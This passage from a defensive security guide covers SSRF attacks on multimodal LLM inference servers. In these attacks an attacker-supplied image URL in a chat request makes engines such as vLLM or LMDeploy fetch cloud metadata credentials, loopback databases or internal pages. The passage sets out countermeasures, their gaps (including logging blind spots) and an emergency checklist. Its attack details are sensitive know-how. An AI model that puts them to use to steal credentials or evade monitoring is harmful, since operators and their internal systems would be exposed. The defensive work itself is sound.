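The choice of hop limit hardly matters for an image_url attack, because the media loader never sends the PUT request needed to get a token. The limit helps against someone who can run code inside a container, for example through vLLM's code interpreter. Operators should set it to 1 where no container needs the machine's role, and 2 where one does. Setting the limit to 1 while leaving IMDSv1 on achieves almost nothing. AWS notes that some of its software falls back to IMDSv1 when a token fails to reach a container, so plain GET requests evidently still work from inside the container.

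Amazon's container service, ECS, offers a firmer block. The setting `ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS=true` cuts containers off from the machine's metadata if each task has its own network interface, according to AWS's question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post. Containers that share the machine's network can't be blocked this way. ECS containers can also get credentials from a different address, 169.254.170.2, to which the IMDSv2 setting doesn't apply. The path there includes a random identifier, so an attacker can't simply guess it.

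### Google and Azure

Google and Microsoft require a fixed header instead of a session. Google's metadata server denies any request without `Metadata-Flavor: Google`, according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*. The server is also reachable at metadata.google.internal and metadata.goog, so a filter that searches prompts for 169.254.169.254 would miss requests that use those names. The header rule still applies to them. On Azure, a request must include `Metadata: true` and must not include X-Forwarded-For, a header that many proxies add, according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*.

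AWS argues that requiring a fixed header is weaker than requiring a token because many SSRF flaws let attackers set headers. That criticism is fair in general, but it doesn't apply when the attacker controls only an image's URL. All three clouds can therefore stop credential theft through a plain image request, and Google and Azure do so by default.

Azure also has a stricter system, the Metadata Security Protocol, which Microsoft made generally available in November 2025, according to *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025). An agent inside the virtual machine identifies the program behind each metadata request and signs the request if the program has permission. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests, so bypassing the agent doesn't help an attacker. By default, every program has permission, so the agent would sign a forged request from the inference engine until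 the operator writes a list of permitted programs that leaves the engine out. Microsoft doesn't yet support the protocol on some common server operating systems, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.

### Egress filtering

Egress filtering limits where a server may send requests. On AWS, the usual tool is a security group, a set of rules attached to a machine's network interface. Sysdig and OX Security recommend egress filtering against the LMDeploy flaws, and OX Security specifically advises blocking the metadata address.

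AWS states that security groups don't filter traffic to the instance metadata service or the ECS task metadata endpoint, so a machine could still read its own credentials after an operator removed every outbound rule. Security groups also don't filter requests to Amazon's DNS servers. An engine whose other outbound traffic is blocked may therefore still look up a name on the attacker's domain, which reveals the attempted request to the attacker.

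Rules enforced outside the machine also can't block loopback traffic, because it never leaves the machine. A security group can stop the engine from contacting the company's payroll server, but not from contacting a Redis database on the same machine.

Within those limits, outbound rules are valuable because they don't depend on the engine's code. They apply to every download, including those from a batch runner that ignores the allowlist. Sysdig recommends a strict rule that lets an inference server reach only model storage and logging services. This blocks all downloads from the web, so it suits a server that accepts only embedded images.

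A server that downloads from arbitrary sites needs a rule that allows every public address and no private one. Security groups have no "deny" rules, so the operator has to list everything outside the three private blocks, which takes about 30 IPv4 ranges. It is often easier to restrict the internal servers instead, so that a payroll server, for example, accepts connections only from the machines that use it. A Kubernetes network policy can allow all addresses except stated ranges.

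Firewall rules on the machine itself cover both gaps. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows how to block one user account from the metadata service with iptables, the standard Linux firewall tool. If the engine runs under an account named vllm, these two rules stop it from reaching the metadata service and a Redis database on loopback:

```
iptables -A OUTPUT -d 169.254.169.254 -m owner --uid-owner vllm -j REJECT
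iptables -A OUTPUT -o lo -p tcp --dport 6379 -m owner --uid-owner vllm -j REJECT
```

The rules disappear at the next restart unless the operator saves them. They cover only IPv4, so a machine with Amazon's IPv6 metadata address turned on needs a matching IPv6 rule. They also don't apply to traffic from a container on its own virtual network, which passes through a different part of the firewall.

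The first rule will break an engine that uses the machine's role to fetch its model. To avoid this, the operator can have another account download the model before the engine starts, so the engine never needs the metadata service.

### Roles, passwords and proxies

The same arrangement allows a narrower role that can read just one model's files. An attacker who gets the credentials can then access only those files, which may be public anyway. Some servers need no role because their operators have already copied the model to disk.

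Passwords on Redis, MySQL and internal web pages protect the contents of those services from any request that lacks them, however it arrives. An attacker may still learn that a port is open. Sysdig advises operators to require a login even on services that only the machine itself can reach. The main drawback is that every program that uses such a service then needs the password.

A reverse proxy that allows only chat requests still lets the image_url attack through, because the attack arrives in a chat request. To stop it, the proxy also has to read each request's body and reject or replace any web addresses.

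A filter that removes only image_url misses the other media fields and the differently named image field in vLLM's Anthropic-style API. A stricter filter rebuilds the request from known parts, accepts media only if it starts with "data:", and drops everything else. For TGI, it must also remove image links from the prompt's text. The operator also has to close every route around the proxy, including vLLM's optional gRPC port, which has no authentication.

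### Noticing an attack

Amazon's network logs don't record requests to the instance metadata service. AWS's *Flow log limitations* says that flow logs, which record a network's connections, leave out traffic to the service's address, 169.254.169.254. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists the same gap for the tool that copies network traffic for inspection. Flow logs also omit connections within a single machine, according to an accepted answer in AWS re:Post's *Do VPC flow logs record traffics where an EC2 instance communicates with*. Alerts for both kinds of request therefore have to come from the machine itself.

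Sysdig recommends that engines log the IP address behind every download and that operators raise an alert for any internal address. The log is needed because a redirect or DNS rebinding attack leaves only a harmless-looking public name in the prompt. Sysdig also lists ports to watch closely, including 5432 (Postgres), 9200 (Elasticsearch) and 2375 (Docker).

Falco, an open-source monitoring program, can monitor an engine from outside. Sysdig's rules for Falco raise an alert when a container contacts a metadata service. They also raise one whenever an engine legitimately fetches its own credentials, so an operator should first record the engine's normal behaviour and exclude it from the alerts.

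Some useful signs of an attack are free to collect. After a company moves its software to IMDSv2, the MetadataNoToken metric should stay at zero, and any later rise could be a forged request. Repeated decoding errors from one caller suggest that the caller is requesting content that isn't an image. vLLM's User-Agent header makes past attacks easier to find in an internal web server's logs, which should show no downloads by vLLM unless that server stores images. LMDeploy sends a Windows browser's User-Agent, which looks odd in a request from a Linux GPU server.

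### The measures against the hard cases

In the table, the first four attacks and the last one target a web page on another machine in the private network. For the loopback database and the metadata service, the attacker sends the internal address directly. The second code path skips the media loader's checks, as vLLM's batch runner did.

| Measure | Direct internal address | Parser disagreement | Redirect | DNS rebinding | Loopback database | Metadata service | Second code path |
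|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that admits only embedded media | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Only if it filters that field |
| Isolated download service, with the engine's outbound traffic blocked | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| vLLM allowlist (0.17.0 or later), redirects on | Stops | Stops | Fails if a listed host redirects | Stops, unless the attacker controls a listed name | Stops | Stops | Fails |
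| vLLM allowlist (0.17.0 or later), redirects off | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, unless the attacker controls a listed name | Stops | Stops | Fails |
| All six download steps | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fails |
| IMDSv2 only, or a required header | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Stops | Fails |
| AWS security group without private addresses | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fails | Fails | Stops |
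| Firewall rules on the machine | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Narrow cloud role | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Limits the damage | Fails |
| Password on the loopback database | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Protects the data | Fails | Fails |
| Alerts on the machine | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

Two of these defences protect less than their entries suggest. Firewall rules on the machine stop everything only if the engine needs no internal address for its own work, because an attacker can target any address the rules exempt. The isolated download service stops a second code path from reaching other machines, but a block applied outside the engine won't stop that path from reaching loopback or the metadata service.

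The weaker measures work well together. A vLLM server with an allowlist and redirects disabled is still exposed through a second code path that these settings don't cover. A security group blocks that path's requests to other machines, mandatory IMDSv2 stops it from obtaining credentials, and passwords protect the databases on loopback. None of these measures requires new software, and each still works if another fails.

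### What the protection costs

The right combination of defences depends mostly on where the images come from. A company that processes its own product photos can allowlist a single host without losing anything. A business whose customers upload files from their phones can embed the images in the request, so the engine never needs to download anything.

A public chatbot whose users paste links from anywhere is harder to protect, because an allowlist doesn't suit it. Letting the engine download from every public address keeps the feature, but safety then depends on implementing all six steps correctly in every code path, and no vLLM setting provides that. An isolated download service is better, but it adds another system to run and a short delay before each answer. Some operators may decide that links aren't worth the trouble and ask users to upload the picture. That seems a small loss for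 most chatbots, but it breaks programs written for OpenAI's API that send image URLs.

Mandatory IMDSv2 and a narrow role are worth having in all these cases, because they take little work and don't affect users.

### With hours before a patch

No fixed version of SGLang is on record, and a redirect flaw in LMDeploy was public before a release fixed it. When operators have no patch, the order in which they apply other defences matters, because some take minutes and others need a restart or a new service.

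1. Stop web addresses before they reach the engine. Filter them at the proxy, and close the engine's port to everyone except the proxy. If nobody can write a reliable filter quickly, switch the vision model off until someone can.
2. Require IMDSv2 on Amazon machines. The change applies to a running machine without a restart. Check MetadataNoToken first, to see whether any software will lose access.
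3. Remove private addresses from the outbound rules, and add firewall rules on the machine for loopback and the metadata service. Watch the engine for a few minutes afterwards in case it needed one of those connections.
4. Revoke the role's current credentials if strangers could reach the server. Do this after steps 1 to 3, because an attacker who can still send forged requests could simply collect the new set. The engine's own copy will stop working too, so model loading may fail until AWS issues replacements.
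5. Search the logs of internal web services for requests from the inference server, going back at least to the day the flaw became public.
6. Add passwords to databases on the machine and narrow its role. These changes can break other programs, so they are better made with time to test them.
7. Install the patch when it appears, after confirming that the release contains the repair. Then run a harmless web server on the engine's loopback address and send the engine two test prompts, one with that address and one with a public address that redirects to it. If either request arrives, the flaw is still open.
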